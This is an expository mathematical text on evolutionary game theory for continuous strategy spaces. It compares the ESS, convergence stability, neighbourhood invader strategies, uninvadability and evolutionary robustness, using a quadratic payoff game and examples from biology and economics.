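Convergence stability requires π11 + π12 to be negative, so the two conditions differ only in the weight they give to π11. The reason for the half is easiest to see from best replies. When a is negative, a mutant's payoff az² + bzy is a parabola in z that peaks at the best reply to y. The parabola is symmetric, so a mutant earns more than the residents exactly when it is closer to the best reply than they are. The successful mutants fill an interval with y at one end and the best reply in the middle. For a = −1 and positive y:

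| b | best reply to y | mutants that can invade y | status of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25y | between −0.5y and y | CSS and NIS |
| 1.5 | 0.75y | between 0.5y and y | CSS, but not an NIS |
| 3 | 1.5y | between y and 2y | ESS only |

In the first row, the interval includes 0, so a mutant playing 0 can invade. In the second, the interval lies between y and 0 but does not reach 0. In general, a local ESS is convergence stable if, when the residents move away from it, the best reply moves less far than they do. It is an NIS if the best reply moves less than half as far. A local ESS that is an NIS is therefore always a CSS.

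### A CSS that cannot invade

The middle row, with a = −1 and b = 1.5, is the advertising game in which small steps lead to 0. If a population contains only 0 and some other strategy y, the payoffs to the row player are:

| | against 0 | against y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | −y² | 0.5y² |

Among residents at 0, a rare y earns −y² and dies out. Among residents at y, a rare 0 earns nothing while the residents earn 0.5y² each, so it dies out too. Neither can invade the other. If y has a share p of the population, its players average

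0.5y²p − y²(1 − p) = y²(1.5p − 1),

which is positive when p is above two thirds. Above that share y takes over, and below it 0 does. The threshold is the same for every y, so bringing the residents closer to 0 does not help. If 30 per cent of a population at 0.001 switched to 0 all at once, the switchers would still lose out to those who stayed.

Small mutations avoid the obstacle, for instance by taking the population from 0.1 to 0.06 and then to 0.04. Yet the 0.04 strategy could not invade the original residents directly, nor could they invade it. Each strategy in the sequence beats the one immediately before it, but not necessarily those further back.

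The same thing happens in *Modeling microbial metabolic trade-offs in a chemostat* (2020), which models microbes in a vessel with a constant inflow of nutrients and outflow of liquid. A strain labelled Blue gives way to one labelled Deep Purple through four successive replacements, each by a strain with a slightly different metabolism. But Blue and Deep Purple are bistable, meaning that whichever is established keeps the other out. A competition experiment between the two would therefore not reveal that evolution leads from Blue to Deep Purple.

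Geritz and colleagues point out that a population approaches a CSS that is not an NIS always from the same side, in an infinite series of ever smaller steps. In this game, each step can at most halve the distance, so a population that started at 0.1 is still at least 0.003 away after five replacements. When b = 0.5, by contrast, a single mutation can reach the strategy, and others can overshoot it.

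In *Life histories with lottery competition in a stochastic environment: ESSs which do not prevail* (1995), Kisdi and Meszéna studied ESSs among organisms that compete by lottery for vacant living sites in a fluctuating environment. The established strategy affects a newcomer's growth by influencing how many sites are vacant. As a result, some ESSs lack the other properties expected of an optimal strategy, and where there are several ESSs, history determines which one the population reaches.

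### An invader that is not an equilibrium

Reversing the signs, so that a = 1 and b = −1.5, changes the sign of every payoff in the table above. A rare 0 now has an advantage of 0.5y² over residents at y, so 0 is an NIS. But a rare y has an advantage of y² over residents at 0, so 0 is not an ESS. It isn't convergence stable either, because 2a + b is +0.5.

Among residents at 0.1, a mutant at 0.09 fails and one at 0.11 succeeds, so a population that changes by small steps moves away from 0. A mutant that jumps to 0 still succeeds, because only mutants between 0.05 and 0.1 fail.

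However, the jump does not return the population to 0. As 0 becomes common, y becomes rare and gains the advantage. As before, the two strategies earn the same when y has a share of two thirds, but that share is now a stable mixture instead of a threshold. A strategy that can invade its neighbours may therefore be unable to replace them.

### When does a successful invader take over?

Adaptive dynamics usually treats a successful invasion as a replacement. Geritz (2005), in *Resident-invader dynamics and the coexistence of similar strategies*, asked when this is justified. In models where population sizes can vary, there are two ways y can fail to replace x, even if y can invade x and x cannot invade y. In "unprotected coexistence", the strategies settle into a mixture, although x could not recover if it became rare. In "the resident strikes back", the invader's arrival shifts the residents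 to a different stable population size, at which the invader dies out.

Similar strategies are much better behaved because of a result called the *tube theorem*, which Geritz and co-workers had proved earlier. If two strategies were identical, a population could be divided between them in any proportion and stay that way, so there would be a whole line of equilibria with the same total size. When the strategies differ slightly, the total hardly changes while the shares slowly shift along this line. The population stays inside a narrow tube around it. This excludes most cases of the resident striking back, but the shift could still stall partway. Geritz went on to show that, for a single trait, there is generally at most one place inside the tube where it can stop, and that the two invasion tests determine what happens:

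| can y invade x? | can x invade y? | outcome |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | y replaces x |
| no | yes | x stays and y dies out |
| yes | yes | both persist in a stable mixture |
| no | no | the initial shares decide which one wins |

The game with a = −1 and b = 1.5 belongs in the last row, and the game with the signs reversed belongs in the row above it. *Resident-invader dynamics of similar strategies in fluctuating environments* (Cai and Geritz, 2020) extends the classification to populations whose size varies with the weather or through their own cycles. Even when the total population size varies greatly, the invader's share still changes slowly, and the invasion tests still predict the outcome.

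Far from a singular strategy, only the first two rows occur when mutations are small, so invasion implies replacement. The quadratic game shows why. Let the mutant play y + h and have a share p. Its lead over the residents is

(2a + b)yh + (a + bp)h².

The first term is the selection gradient multiplied by the size of the mutation, and it does not depend on p. If h is small compared with y, this term dominates, and a mutant that leads when rare still leads when common. Close to the singular strategy, y is also small, so the second term can be as large as the first, and the lead may change sign as the mutant spreads. Geritz's theorem has the same limitation, because it covers only smaller and smaller mutations as the residents approach a singular strategy.

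For a jump to x* itself, h = −y, so the mutation is as large as the residents' distance from the singular strategy. The small-mutation argument therefore never applies, however close the residents are. The formula then gives x* an advantage of −(a + b)y² when it is rare, which changes steadily to −ay² as it approaches fixation. x* can displace its neighbours from any starting share only if both values are positive, meaning that it can invade them and they cannot invade it. Muir calls a strategy with both properties an *ESNIS* (evolutionarily stable neighbourhood invader strategy).

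Muir tested the difference in models of competing species, where a "coalition" is a set of strategies played by several species. For the standard Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each species' growth rate falls linearly with the numbers of its competitors, Muir proved that an ESNIS coalition displaces any mix of incumbents. Coalitions that were only NISs were less predictable. One such pair, with trait values of about 1.45 and −0.90, entered a habitat occupied by a species with a trait value of 2.22 but did not eliminate it. Simulations with other equations were inconclusive.

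Cantrell, Cosner and Lam (2017), in *Resident-Invader Dynamics in Infinite Dimensional Systems*, proved similar results for populations spread over space. In one application, animals differ only in how strongly they move towards places with more resources. If the resources do not vary too sharply and random movement is slow, animals with a certain intermediate strength displace those with any slightly different strength, whatever the initial numbers. The introduction claims that any strategy that is both evolutionarily stable and convergence stable can displace its neighbours in this way, but the game with a = −1 and b = 1.5 is a counterexample. The theorem is still correct because the condition they label "CSS" includes the NIS inequality.

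Even away from singular strategies, a small mutation can have an unexpected outcome if the residents' equilibrium is about to disappear. Geritz describes a competition model in which a population has two stable sizes. Evolution by small steps takes the trait to a point where the current size is barely sustainable. An invader then shifts the residents to the other size and goes extinct. Selection now favours change in the opposite direction until the same thing happens at the other end, so the trait cycles indefinitely. In a related model, the other stable size is zero, and the population evolves to its own extinction. Neither can happen in the quadratic game, because it tracks only the share of each strategy and not the population's size.

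### When strategies arrive in one jump

If new strategies arise only by small mutations in a uniform population, the NIS condition has little bearing on how that population evolves. The condition matters when x* can appear among its neighbours without having to evolve through small mutations. For instance, a population that contains many strategies may already include x* at a low frequency, or migration can introduce it.

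With a = −1 and b = 1.5, a few migrants from a mainland at 0 cannot establish themselves on an island at 0.1, nor can a few islanders on the mainland. The two populations can remain different despite regular contact, until suitable small mutations arise on the island. If migrants interbreed with islanders and the offspring are intermediate, however, a first-generation hybrid plays 0.05 and does as well as the islanders. Its offspring with an islander would play 0.075 and do better than the islanders. Migration could then supply the small changes that would otherwise have to come from mutation.

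An old strategy can also return. Suppose a run of dry years moves a plant population from strategy 0 to 0.1, then the rains come back and 0 is the CSS again. Seeds that lay dormant through the drought still carry the old strategy. If b = 0.5, a few of these seeds are enough for 0 to take over. If b = 1.5, the old type dies out unless it makes up more than a third of the population, even though the population is evolving towards it.

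In human settings, large jumps are common because people can copy a foreign practice or revive an abandoned one in full. Suppose that the firms whose strategy is their advertising budget, again with b = 1.5, all spend 0.1 above the customary level. A firm that cuts its excess by a quarter raises its payoff from 0.005 to about 0.0056, but the payoff of a firm that goes straight back to the customary level falls to 0. Gradual cuts would raise a firm's payoff at every stage, although an observer who saw the second firm's loss might conclude that the industry is stuck. An agreement to return to the customary level together could also work if more than a third of the firms joined. They would then earn more than the rest, which would have a reason to follow.

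## What does it take to resist every small mixture of mutants?

Every invasion test so far has added one mutant strategy at a time, but different mutants can appear together. If all the firms in an industry advertise at the customary level and a few begin to experiment, some will spend more, some less, and one perhaps far more. An ESS drives out each of these departures when it occurs alone and is rare enough, but it may fail against several at once. How rare is "rare enough" may also differ from one mutant to another.

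In the hawk–dove game, a mixture of mutants can persist even though each type would die out alone. If every animal plays Hawk half the time, which is the ESS, and a few mutants arrive, half always playing Hawk and half always playing Dove, the average opponent stays the same. Every strategy earns ½ against that opponent, so selection does not act against the group, whatever its size. This matters little with two pure strategies, because payoffs depend only on the average frequency of Hawk. But payoffs for continuous strategies are normally nonlinear, so two populations with the same average strategy can have quite different payoffs, and the description of a population must include the whole distribution of strategies.

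### Populations as distributions

A *population state* P is a probability distribution over strategies, which gives the share of individuals whose strategy lies in any given set. If everyone plays x, the population state is δ_x, which puts all the weight on x. Bomze (1991), in *Cross entropy minimization in uninvadable states of complex populations*, argued that a model that already treats the population as infinite has no reason to limit it to finitely many strategies.

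Let E(Q,P) be the average payoff to members of a group Q who meet random members of a population P:

E(Q,P) = ∫∫ π(x,y) Q(dx) P(dy).

If a share ε of population P switches to Q, the new state is R = (1 − ε)P + εQ, and its average payoff is (1 − ε)E(P,R) + εE(Q,R). The residents therefore out-earn the mutant group exactly when they earn more than the average:

E(P,R) > E(R,R).

The three definitions below all use this inequality and differ only in the disturbed populations R for which it must hold. The inequality compares groups, so one type of mutant can do better than the residents as long as the others do badly enough to outweigh it.

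### When are two populations close?

With finitely many strategies, two populations are close if each strategy has nearly the same share in both. At least two reasonable definitions extend this to a continuum of strategies.

The *variational distance* between P and Q is

‖P − Q‖ = 2 sup |P(B) − Q(B)|,

where the supremum runs over all sets B of strategies. It ranges from 0 to 2. Two populations are near only if almost the same share of individuals plays exactly the same strategies. The *weak topology* also counts populations as near if everyone's strategy has shifted slightly. One way to measure this is the Prohorov distance, the smallest ε for which all but a share ε of one population can pair off with members of the other whose strategies differ from theirs by no more than ε.

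If everyone in one population plays 0 and everyone in another plays 0.001, the variational distance between them is 2, the largest possible, because no strategy is played in both. The Prohorov distance is only 0.001. If instead one individual in a hundred switches from 0 to 1 and the rest still play 0, the variational distance from the original population is 0.02 and the Prohorov distance is 0.01, so the populations are near in both senses. Van Veelen and Spreij (2009), in *Evolution in games with a continuous action space*, note that the Prohorov distance is never more than half the variational distance. Populations that are near in the variational sense are therefore also near in the weak sense, and the weak topology counts additional populations as near.

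The variational distance from R to the uniform population δ_x* is twice the share of R that does not play x* (Cressman, 2004, *Dynamic Stability of the Replicator Equation with Continuous Strategy Space*). In the weak topology, R is close to δ_x* if nearly everyone in R plays a strategy close to x*.

The choice between the variational distance and the weak topology depends on which disturbances one expects. Oechssler and Riedel (1998), in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Infinite Strategy Spaces*, defended the variational distance by arguing that turning one uniform population into another requires every individual to mutate, which would be very rare. But they soon took up the weak topology, which, as Cressman explains, allows for both large changes by a few players and small changes by many. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel (2005), in *Stability of the Replicator Equation for a Single-Species*, also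 consider the weak topology a better fit for biology. Van Veelen and Spreij want a neighbourhood to contain the states that mutations or shocks are relatively likely to produce. By that standard, the variational distance suits independent copying errors that strike a few individuals, while the weak topology suits shocks that shift everyone slightly, such as a cold spring that makes every bird arrive a day late.

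### Three definitions

A population state P is

- *uninvadable* if there is one share ε̄ > 0 such that E(P,R) > E(R,R) for every R = (1 − ε)P + εQ with 0 < ε < ε̄, whatever the mutant group Q ≠ P;
- *strongly uninvadable* if there is a distance d > 0 such that E(P,R) > E(R,R) for every R ≠ P within variational distance d of P;
- *evolutionarily robust* if E(P,R) > E(R,R) for every R ≠ P close enough to P in the weak topology.

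Bomze credits Vickers and Cannings (1987) with the idea of a barrier common to all mutants, and introduced strong uninvadability in two papers of 1990 and 1991. Oechssler and Riedel introduced robustness in *On the dynamic foundation of evolutionary stability in continuous models* (2000; journal version 2002). Van Veelen and Spreij treat strong uninvadability and robustness as a single property, "local superiority", under two different distances. If a share ε of the population switches strategy, the population state moves by a variational distance of at most 2ε, so every strongly uninvadable state is uninvadable. Every robust state is strongly uninvadable, because it must also beat the extra neighbours that the weak topology includes.

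The terms are easy to confuse. Bomze points out that Maynard Smith used "uninvadable" as a synonym for evolutionarily stable. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a "robust equilibrium" is defined by surviving small changes in the payoffs rather than in the population.

### Why an ESS can lack a common barrier

Let strategies lie between −1 and 1, with payoff

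π(x,y) = −x⁴ + xy,

and let everyone play 0. A lone mutant y earns −y⁴ while the residents earn 0, so 0 is a strict Nash equilibrium and an ESS. Now let the mutants have a share ε. They meet one another with probability ε and earn −y⁴ + εy², so they lose to the residents only if

ε < y².

The barrier is 25 per cent against mutants at 0.5, 1 per cent against mutants at 0.1, and 0.01 per cent against mutants at 0.01. The barrier is positive against every mutant, but no single positive barrier holds against all of them. Strategy 0 is therefore an ESS but not uninvadable. *Evolutionary dynamics on infinite strategy spaces* (Oechssler and Riedel, 2001), the final published version of their 1998 paper, contains the same example with 4xy in place of xy.

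The barrier shrinks because a mutant with a small deviation y loses y⁴ in meetings with residents but gains y² in meetings with other mutants, and for small y the gain is much larger than the loss. In the quadratic game both are proportional to y², so the barrier does not depend on the size of the mutation. The same holds approximately near any interior singular strategy with π11 < 0. If the payoff is smooth and the strategy range is closed and bounded, a strict Nash equilibrium with π11 < 0 has a common barrier. Close to x*, a mutant's loss against residents is at least a constant times its squared deviation. The gain from meeting other mutants is at most another constant times the average squared deviation, because the first-order effect vanishes at x*. Far from x*, the loss stays above a fixed positive amount.

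The quartic example is therefore rather special, since it needs a curvature of exactly zero. It also matters little in practice, because mutants at 0.01 with twice their threshold share earn only 0.00000001 more than the residents. Chance would outweigh that advantage in most real populations.

Van Veelen and Spreij proved that when payoffs are continuous and the range is closed and bounded, barriers can vanish only along a sequence of mutant groups that approaches the resident state in the weak topology. If the range is unbounded, barriers can also vanish as mutants get farther from the resident. Cressman discusses an example from Oechssler and Riedel with payoff −x² + x²y², in which 0 is again a strict Nash equilibrium. When mutants at s make up a share ε of the population, they earn −s² + εs⁴ and residents earn 0, so the barrier is 1/s². Mutants at 10 can invade once their share exceeds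 1 per cent, and mutants at 100 once it exceeds 0.01 per cent. If the range stops at 2, the common barrier is one quarter.

Rounding strategies to a grid restores a common barrier, but it may be too small to matter in practice. If strategies in the quartic game come in steps of 0.01, strategy 0 is uninvadable with a barrier of 0.0001. Something similar happens when two firms that sell identical goods compete on price. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and firms with equal prices split it. Suppose prices come in steps, and the whole market is worth 1 at the lowest price above cost and 100 at the most profitable price. If all firms charge the lowest price above cost, each earns ½ when it meets another. Firms that charge the most profitable price sell nothing against them but earn 50 against each other, so the barrier is 1/99. Finer steps bring the lowest price closer to cost and reduce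 the barrier towards zero. When price varies continuously, the only equilibrium is to charge exactly cost, and Oechssler and Riedel note that it is not even an ESS.

### When everyone plays the same strategy

For a uniform population δ_x*, in which everyone plays x*, strong uninvadability is equivalent to uninvadability. If a population R lies within variational distance d of δ_x*, a share of at least 1 − d/2 still plays exactly x*. R is therefore the original population with a share of at most d/2 replaced by mutants. Uninvadability already covers all such populations when d is small, because it requires a single invasion barrier that holds against every mutant group, as Oechssler and Riedel observe in their 1998 proof.

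In the quadratic game π(x,y) = ax² + bxy, let everyone play 0 until a share ε switches to a mixture of strategies with mean μ and variance v. The residents earn nothing, so their lead over the mutant group is

−av − (a + εb)μ².

If a is negative, the first term is never negative, so differences among the mutants' strategies never help them. If b is zero or negative, the second term is never negative either, and the residents do better than any mixture of mutants, whatever its size. If b is positive, they do better as long as ε is below −a/b. Strategy 0 is therefore strongly uninvadable whenever a is negative.

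When a is zero and b is negative, as in hawk–dove, strategy 0 is an ESS, but a mixture of mutants with mean 0 ties with it whatever the mutants' share of the population. The earlier group of pure Hawks and pure Doves is one such mixture.

With a = −1 and b = 3, the common barrier is one third. It holds against any combination of mutants, near or far, yet small mutations move every nearby population away from 0. With b = 1.5, the barrier is two thirds, and 0 is a CSS but cannot invade its neighbours when rare. Strong uninvadability therefore implies neither the CSS nor the NIS property. Its definition covers only populations in which most members still play exactly 0, whereas convergence stability and the NIS test concern populations in which hardly any do.

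### What robustness adds

Evolutionary robustness includes those populations. Let R be any population with mean m and variance V. In the quadratic game, strategy 0 earns nothing against it, and the population average is aV + (a + b)m², so the lead of 0 over the average is

−aV − (a + b)m².

If everyone shifts to the same small y, then V = 0 and m = y, and the lead is positive only if a + b is negative. If half the population shifts to y and the other half to −y, then m = 0 and V = y², and the lead is positive only if a is negative. When both are negative, 0 beats the average in every other population. Robustness in the quadratic game is therefore exactly the combination of ESS with a negative and NIS, which Muir calls an ESNIS. For a = −1:

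| b | share of mutants that 0 withstands | lead of 0 if everyone plays 0.1 | robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any | +0.005 | yes |
| 1.5 | below 2/3 | −0.005 | no |
| 3 | below 1/3 | −0.020 | no |

The corresponding conditions for other smooth games are π11 < 0 and ½π11 + π12 < 0. They suffice if the strategy is an interior strict Nash equilibrium and the range is closed and bounded, because the few distant mutants that a weak neighbourhood allows then lose to the residents by a fixed margin. They do not suffice on an unlimited range. For example, the payoff −x² + x²y² satisfies both conditions at 0, but 0 has no common barrier on such a range.

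Strong uninvadability and robustness can differ widely in games where payoffs jump. In the *Nash demand game*, two players each demand a share of a resource of size 1. Each gets what it demanded if the demands total at most 1, and otherwise both get nothing. Demanding ½ is a strict Nash equilibrium. Oechssler and Riedel showed that it is uninvadable, and their bound implies that it withstands any mixture of mutants making up less than a quarter of the population.

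Suppose that 80 per cent of players are residents, who demand 0.50, while 10 per cent are mutants who demand 0.49 and 10 per cent are mutants who demand 0.51. The residents average 0.45 because they get nothing when they meet a player who demands 0.51. Players who demand 0.49 can reach a deal with anyone, so they average 0.49, more than the residents. Players who demand 0.51 average only 0.051. This brings the population average down to about 0.41, which is less than the residents' average.

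Now suppose everyone changes their demand by 0.01, half to 0.49 and half to 0.51. A player who still demands ½ succeeds only against those who demand 0.49 and averages 0.25, while the population averages about 0.37. Arbitrarily small changes give nearly the same payoffs, so demanding ½ is not evolutionarily robust, although it is strongly uninvadable.

Cournot competition passes the more demanding test. With linear demand and convex costs, Oechssler and Riedel proved that the equilibrium output earns more than the population average against every other distribution of outputs, however far away. A firm's profit depends on its rivals only through their average output q. If q is above the equilibrium output, the best reply to q is below it, so the equilibrium output lies between the two and earns more than q does. The same argument works in reverse if q is below the equilibrium output. Any spread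 of outputs around q lowers the population's average profit further.

### When the population itself is mixed

The definitions also apply to populations in which several strategies coexist. Take the quadratic game with a = 1 and b = −3, on the range from −1 to 1. Strategy 0 fails as a resident because every mutant can invade it. Consider instead a population P with half its members at −1 and half at 1. Against any population R with mean m and average squared strategy M, members of P earn 1 on average, and R itself averages M − 3m². The lead of P is

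(1 − M) + 3m².

Neither term is negative, and both are zero only if half the population plays −1 and the other half plays 1, which is P itself. This mixed population is therefore evolutionarily robust, although no single strategy in its range is even a Nash equilibrium.

For a mixture of finitely many strategies, uninvadable and strongly uninvadable still coincide. Suppose that P is half −1 and half 1, and that R has 49 per cent at −1, 50 per cent at 1 and 1 per cent at 0.3. Then R is 98 per cent P and 2 per cent a group split evenly between 1 and 0.3. Any population close enough to P in variational distance can be split this way, because it must keep nearly the same share of each strategy as P. It is therefore a small invasion of P, and the barrier common to all mutants covers it. Bomze proved more generally that an uninvadable state is strongly uninvadable if every nearby population consists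 mostly of that state, with a small enough share of something else.

That condition can fail when P contains infinitely many strategies. Let P be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let R be spread evenly between 0.01 and 1. The variational distance is only 0.02, but R is not a mixture containing any proportion of P, because nobody in R plays less than 0.01. The barrier test replaces residents evenly across the whole population, so it does not cover populations like R, from which one small group of residents has disappeared.

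Van Veelen and Spreij built a game in which this omission matters. The residents are spread evenly over an interval, and outsiders replace half of those in a very narrow strip at its upper end. This change is tiny in variational distance. But treated as an invasion of the whole population, it would count as an invader share of one half, because the strip keeps only half its former residents.

Residents in the strip earn a lower payoff when half of their neighbours disappear. The outsiders earned nothing against those neighbours, so they lose nothing and now earn a higher payoff than the residents they replaced. The game has such an outsider for each of a series of ever narrower strips, so there are successful disturbances arbitrarily close to P. The state is uninvadable but not strongly uninvadable.

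An infinitely mixed population can nevertheless pass every test. In the waiting contest, players choose at random how long to persist. Oechssler and Riedel study a version with a longest permitted wait, for which Bishop and Cannings had found the unique equilibrium P*. Its lead over the average in any other population Q is

E(P*,Q) − E(Q,Q) = ∫ [P*(s) − Q(s)]² ds,

where P*(s) and Q(s) are the shares that wait at least s. The integral is positive for every Q other than P*, so P* is robust.

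*Evolutionary Stability of Polymorphic Population States in Continuous Games* extends the theory from uniform populations to finite mixtures. It proves that if such a mixture is strongly uninvadable, populations close to it in variational distance return to it under the replicator equation. It also uses a weaker condition, *strong unbeatability*, which only requires E(P,R) to be at least E(R,R). Under that condition, populations that start near the mixture stay near it, but ties may prevent them from returning to it.

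Ties also arise when many population states are equally good. In hawk–dove with mixed strategies, all populations that play Hawk half the time on average earn the same against one another, so none is strongly uninvadable alone. But each earns more than the average in any population with a different frequency of Hawk, so the set as a whole can resist disturbance even though a population may drift within it. Dharini Hingu later extended strong uninvadability from single states to sets in *Asymptotic stability of strongly uninvadable sets*, and *Dynamically Stable Sets in Infinite Strategy Spaces* gives conditions under which a set of strategies is stable under the replicator equation.

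## How do the concepts imply or exclude one another?

In the quadratic game, strategy 0 is an ESS if a is negative, an NIS if a + b is negative, and convergence stable if 2a + b is negative. Three such properties could combine in eight ways, but two of these are impossible because

2a + b = a + (a + b).

If a and a + b are both negative, so is their sum, and an ESS that is also an NIS must be convergence stable. If both are positive, the sum is positive too, so a strategy that is neither an ESS nor an NIS cannot be convergence stable. Apaloo, Brown and Vincent found that the other six combinations all occur, and that one simple model can produce every one of them. The quadratic game does so as well:

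| a, b | ESS | convergence stable | NIS | CSS | strongly uninvadable | evolutionarily robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| −1, 1.5 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| −1, 3 | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 1, −3 | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, −1.5 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 1, 0 | no | no | no | no | no | no |

A strategy can be only an ESS or only an NIS, but a convergence-stable strategy must also be at least one of the two. If small steps lead to a strategy, it must be able to resist invasion by its neighbours (ESS) or to invade them (NIS).

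The three columns on the right follow from the three on the left because, in this game, every ESS with a < 0 is strongly uninvadable, and a robust strategy is an ESS that is also an NIS. Robustness therefore implies the CSS property, which implies strong uninvadability. The second and third rows show that neither implication can be reversed.

None of this depends on pairwise meetings. Geritz and colleagues start from the invasion payoff s_x(y) of a mutant y among residents x, whatever the reason for it, which might be competition for food or for nesting sites. Near a singular strategy at 0 there are no linear terms, so a smooth invasion payoff is approximately

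s_x(y) = αy² + βxy + γx².

A mutant identical to the residents has no advantage over them, so s_x(x) = 0 and the three coefficients add up to zero, which leaves two of them free. Setting α = a and β = b gives ay² + bxy − (a + b)x², the invasion payoff of the quadratic game.

The argument assumes that a strategy is a single number. With several traits, only one of the two exclusions still holds. Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues (2001), in *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games*, prove that an ESS that is also an NIS remains convergence stable for any number of traits, even if mutations in different traits are correlated. Cressman, Hofbauer and Riedel give a two-trait example of an ESS that is not an NIS. It attracts nearby populations if the traits mutate independently, but repels them if the correlation between mutations exceeds 16/17.

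The other exclusion fails with two traits. Suppose a player's payoff is the sum of contributions from two traits, the first as in the fourth row of the table and the second as in the second row. Mutants that differ in the first trait can invade a population at (0, 0), so (0, 0) is not an ESS. It is not an NIS either, because it cannot invade a population that deviates from it only in the second trait. But it is convergence stable, because small steps reduce the deviations in both traits.

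### One scale for three tests

The ESS test begins with nearly everyone at 0, and the NIS test with nearly nobody there. Between these extremes are populations in which a share p plays 0 and the rest play some other strategy y. A player of 0 earns nothing, and a player of y earns ay² + (1 − p)by². So 0 earns more than the population average when

a + (1 − p)b < 0.

The left-hand side changes linearly from a + b at p = 0 to a at p = 1, and equals (2a + b)/2 at p = ½. The same inequality therefore gives the condition for an NIS when nobody plays 0, for convergence stability when half the population does, and for an ESS when almost everybody does.

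This also explains the number of combinations. If a straight line has the same sign at both ends, it has that sign in the middle too. The middle can have either sign only when the ends have opposite signs, in which case the line crosses zero at p = 1 + a/b. For an ESS, this is the share that strategy 0 must exceed to win. In the fourth and fifth rows the signs are reversed, and strategy 0 spreads only while its share is below two thirds in the fourth row or one third in the fifth.

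Cressman and Apaloo extend the comparison to populations containing any mixture of strategies close to x*. They call x* *neighbourhood p-superior* if it earns more than the average in every such population where a share of at least p, but not everyone, plays it. With p = ½ it is *neighbourhood half-superior*, and with p = 0 it is *neighbourhood superior*. They credit the p = 0 case to Cressman and Hofbauer, who called it local superiority in *Measure Dynamics on a One-Dimensional Continuous Trait Space* (2004).

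In the quadratic game, let the players who do not play 0 have mean μ and variance v. The lead of 0 over the population average is then

−(1 − p)[av + (a + (1 − p)b)μ²].

If a is negative, variation among the other players only helps strategy 0, so a mixture is no harder to beat than a single neighbour. If a is positive, variation hurts strategy 0. For example, when a = 1 and b = −3, strategy 0 played by half the population beats any one neighbour played by the other half. But if the other half divides evenly between y and −y, μ is zero and strategy 0 earns less than the average.

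The words "at least" also matter. A half-superior strategy must do better than average at every share from one half up to almost everyone, so it has to pass the ESS test as well as the test for convergence stability. For an interior singular strategy, Cressman and Apaloo obtain these equivalences:

| x* is | exactly when it is |
|---|---|
| neighbourhood p-superior for some p below 1 | a local ESS |
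| neighbourhood half-superior | a CSS |
| neighbourhood superior | a local ESS and an NIS |

Cressman's *Continuously stable strategies, neighborhood superiority and two-player games with continuous strategy space* (2009) proves that the equivalence in the middle row also holds for asymmetric games, in which the two players have different roles, such as buyer and seller.

The scale also makes it possible to tell the concepts apart by the size of the invasion barrier. For positive b, strategy 0 withstands mutants up to a share of −a/b, if that is below one. A barrier above zero shows only that 0 is an ESS, while one above one half shows that it is also a CSS. If mutants fail at every share, 0 is an NIS or at least ties with the residents when it is the mutant. Strategy 0 is an ESS for both b = 1.5 and b = 3, but a population can reach it by small steps only for b = 1.5, where the barrier is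 two thirds rather than one third. In other smooth games the same rule holds for the barrier against small mutations.

It may seem odd that an evenly divided population has anything to do with evolution by small steps, in which a mutant starts out rare. To see the connection, let half the population play y and the other half z. The lead of z over y is

(a + b/2)(z² − y²).

If 2a + b is negative, whichever of y and z is closer to 0 earns more at even shares, however far apart they are. When y and z are almost identical, their shares hardly affect the comparison, so the one that earns more at even shares can also invade the other. When z is 0, the formula gives the comparison between 0 and y at even shares, the middle of the scale. The sign of 2a + b therefore determines both the result of each small step and whether 0 earns more than y at even shares.

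In a game with two strict Nash equilibria, economists call a strategy *risk-dominant* if it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Cressman connects half-superiority with risk dominance. When a = −1 and b = 1.5, strategy 0 and any other strategy y form such a game. Everyone would get a higher payoff if all played y, but 0 is risk-dominant, and small steps lead to 0. When b = 3, y is risk-dominant as well as giving the higher payoff, and small steps lead away from 0.

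### Can two neighbours invade each other?

Geritz and colleagues classify singular strategies by one more property, namely whether two strategies near x* can each invade the other when rare, and so coexist. In the quadratic game this requires b to be negative, because only then does a mutant's advantage shrink as it spreads. Two strategies y and −y, for example, each have an advantage of −2by² when rare. This gives eight types instead of six:

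| a | b | properties of 0 | can some neighbours invade each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | below 0 | ESS, convergence stable, NIS | yes |
| −1 | 0 to 1 | ESS, convergence stable, NIS | no |
| −1 | 1 to 2 | ESS, convergence stable | no |
| −1 | above 2 | ESS | no |
| 1 | below −2 | convergence stable, NIS | yes |
| 1 | −2 to −1 | NIS | yes |
| 1 | −1 to 0 | none | yes |
| 1 | above 0 | none | no |

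Multiplying a and b by the same positive number does not change any signs, so the table covers every case except the borderline ones. The extra property splits only two of the six earlier combinations, those in which strategy 0 has all of the earlier properties or none of them. In the other four, a and a + b have opposite signs, which determines the sign of b. The sample points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) lie on the line that separates the types.

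Mutual invasion might seem to threaten a CSS, because a population close to one could split in two. Suppose strategies x₁ and x₂ coexist in shares at which they earn the same. A third strategy z then has an advantage over both of

a(z − x₁)(z − x₂).

If a is negative, this is positive only when z lies between x₁ and x₂. Successful mutants therefore narrow the gap, and Geritz and colleagues conclude that the population ends up at the CSS after a series of uniform and divided states. Whether neighbours can invade each other thus makes no difference to the final outcome at a CSS. If a is positive, only mutants outside the gap succeed, and the two strategies diverge. At a singular strategy that is not convergence stable, a uniform population may move away before it can divide.

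A given biological model may be able to produce only some of the eight types. Geritz and colleagues analyse an organism whose offspring disperse at random over several patches, each with limited room and its own ideal trait value. Survival in a patch falls off along a bell-shaped curve as the trait departs from the ideal. Let V be the variance of the ideal values across patches, measured in units of the curve's squared width. Apart from a common factor, their formulas then give

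a = (V − 1)/2 and b = −V.

So 2a + b is always −1, and a + b and b are always negative. However different the patches are, the average of the ideal values is a singular strategy that small steps lead to and that can invade its neighbours, and some of those neighbours can invade each other. The differences between patches affect only whether this strategy is an ESS, and it stops being one when V exceeds 1. For three equally large patches with evenly spaced ideals, V exceeds 1 when adjacent ideals are more than about 1.22 curve widths apart. At V = 3 the model has a = 1 and b = −3, which is the fourth row of the table of six combinations.

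### Why the concepts coincide in matrix games

In a *matrix game*, such as hawk–dove, players meet in pairs and have finitely many pure strategies. At a mixed equilibrium of such a game, a is zero, so a + b and 2a + b both equal b. The NIS and convergence stability conditions therefore both require b to be negative, as does the stability condition for an ESS.

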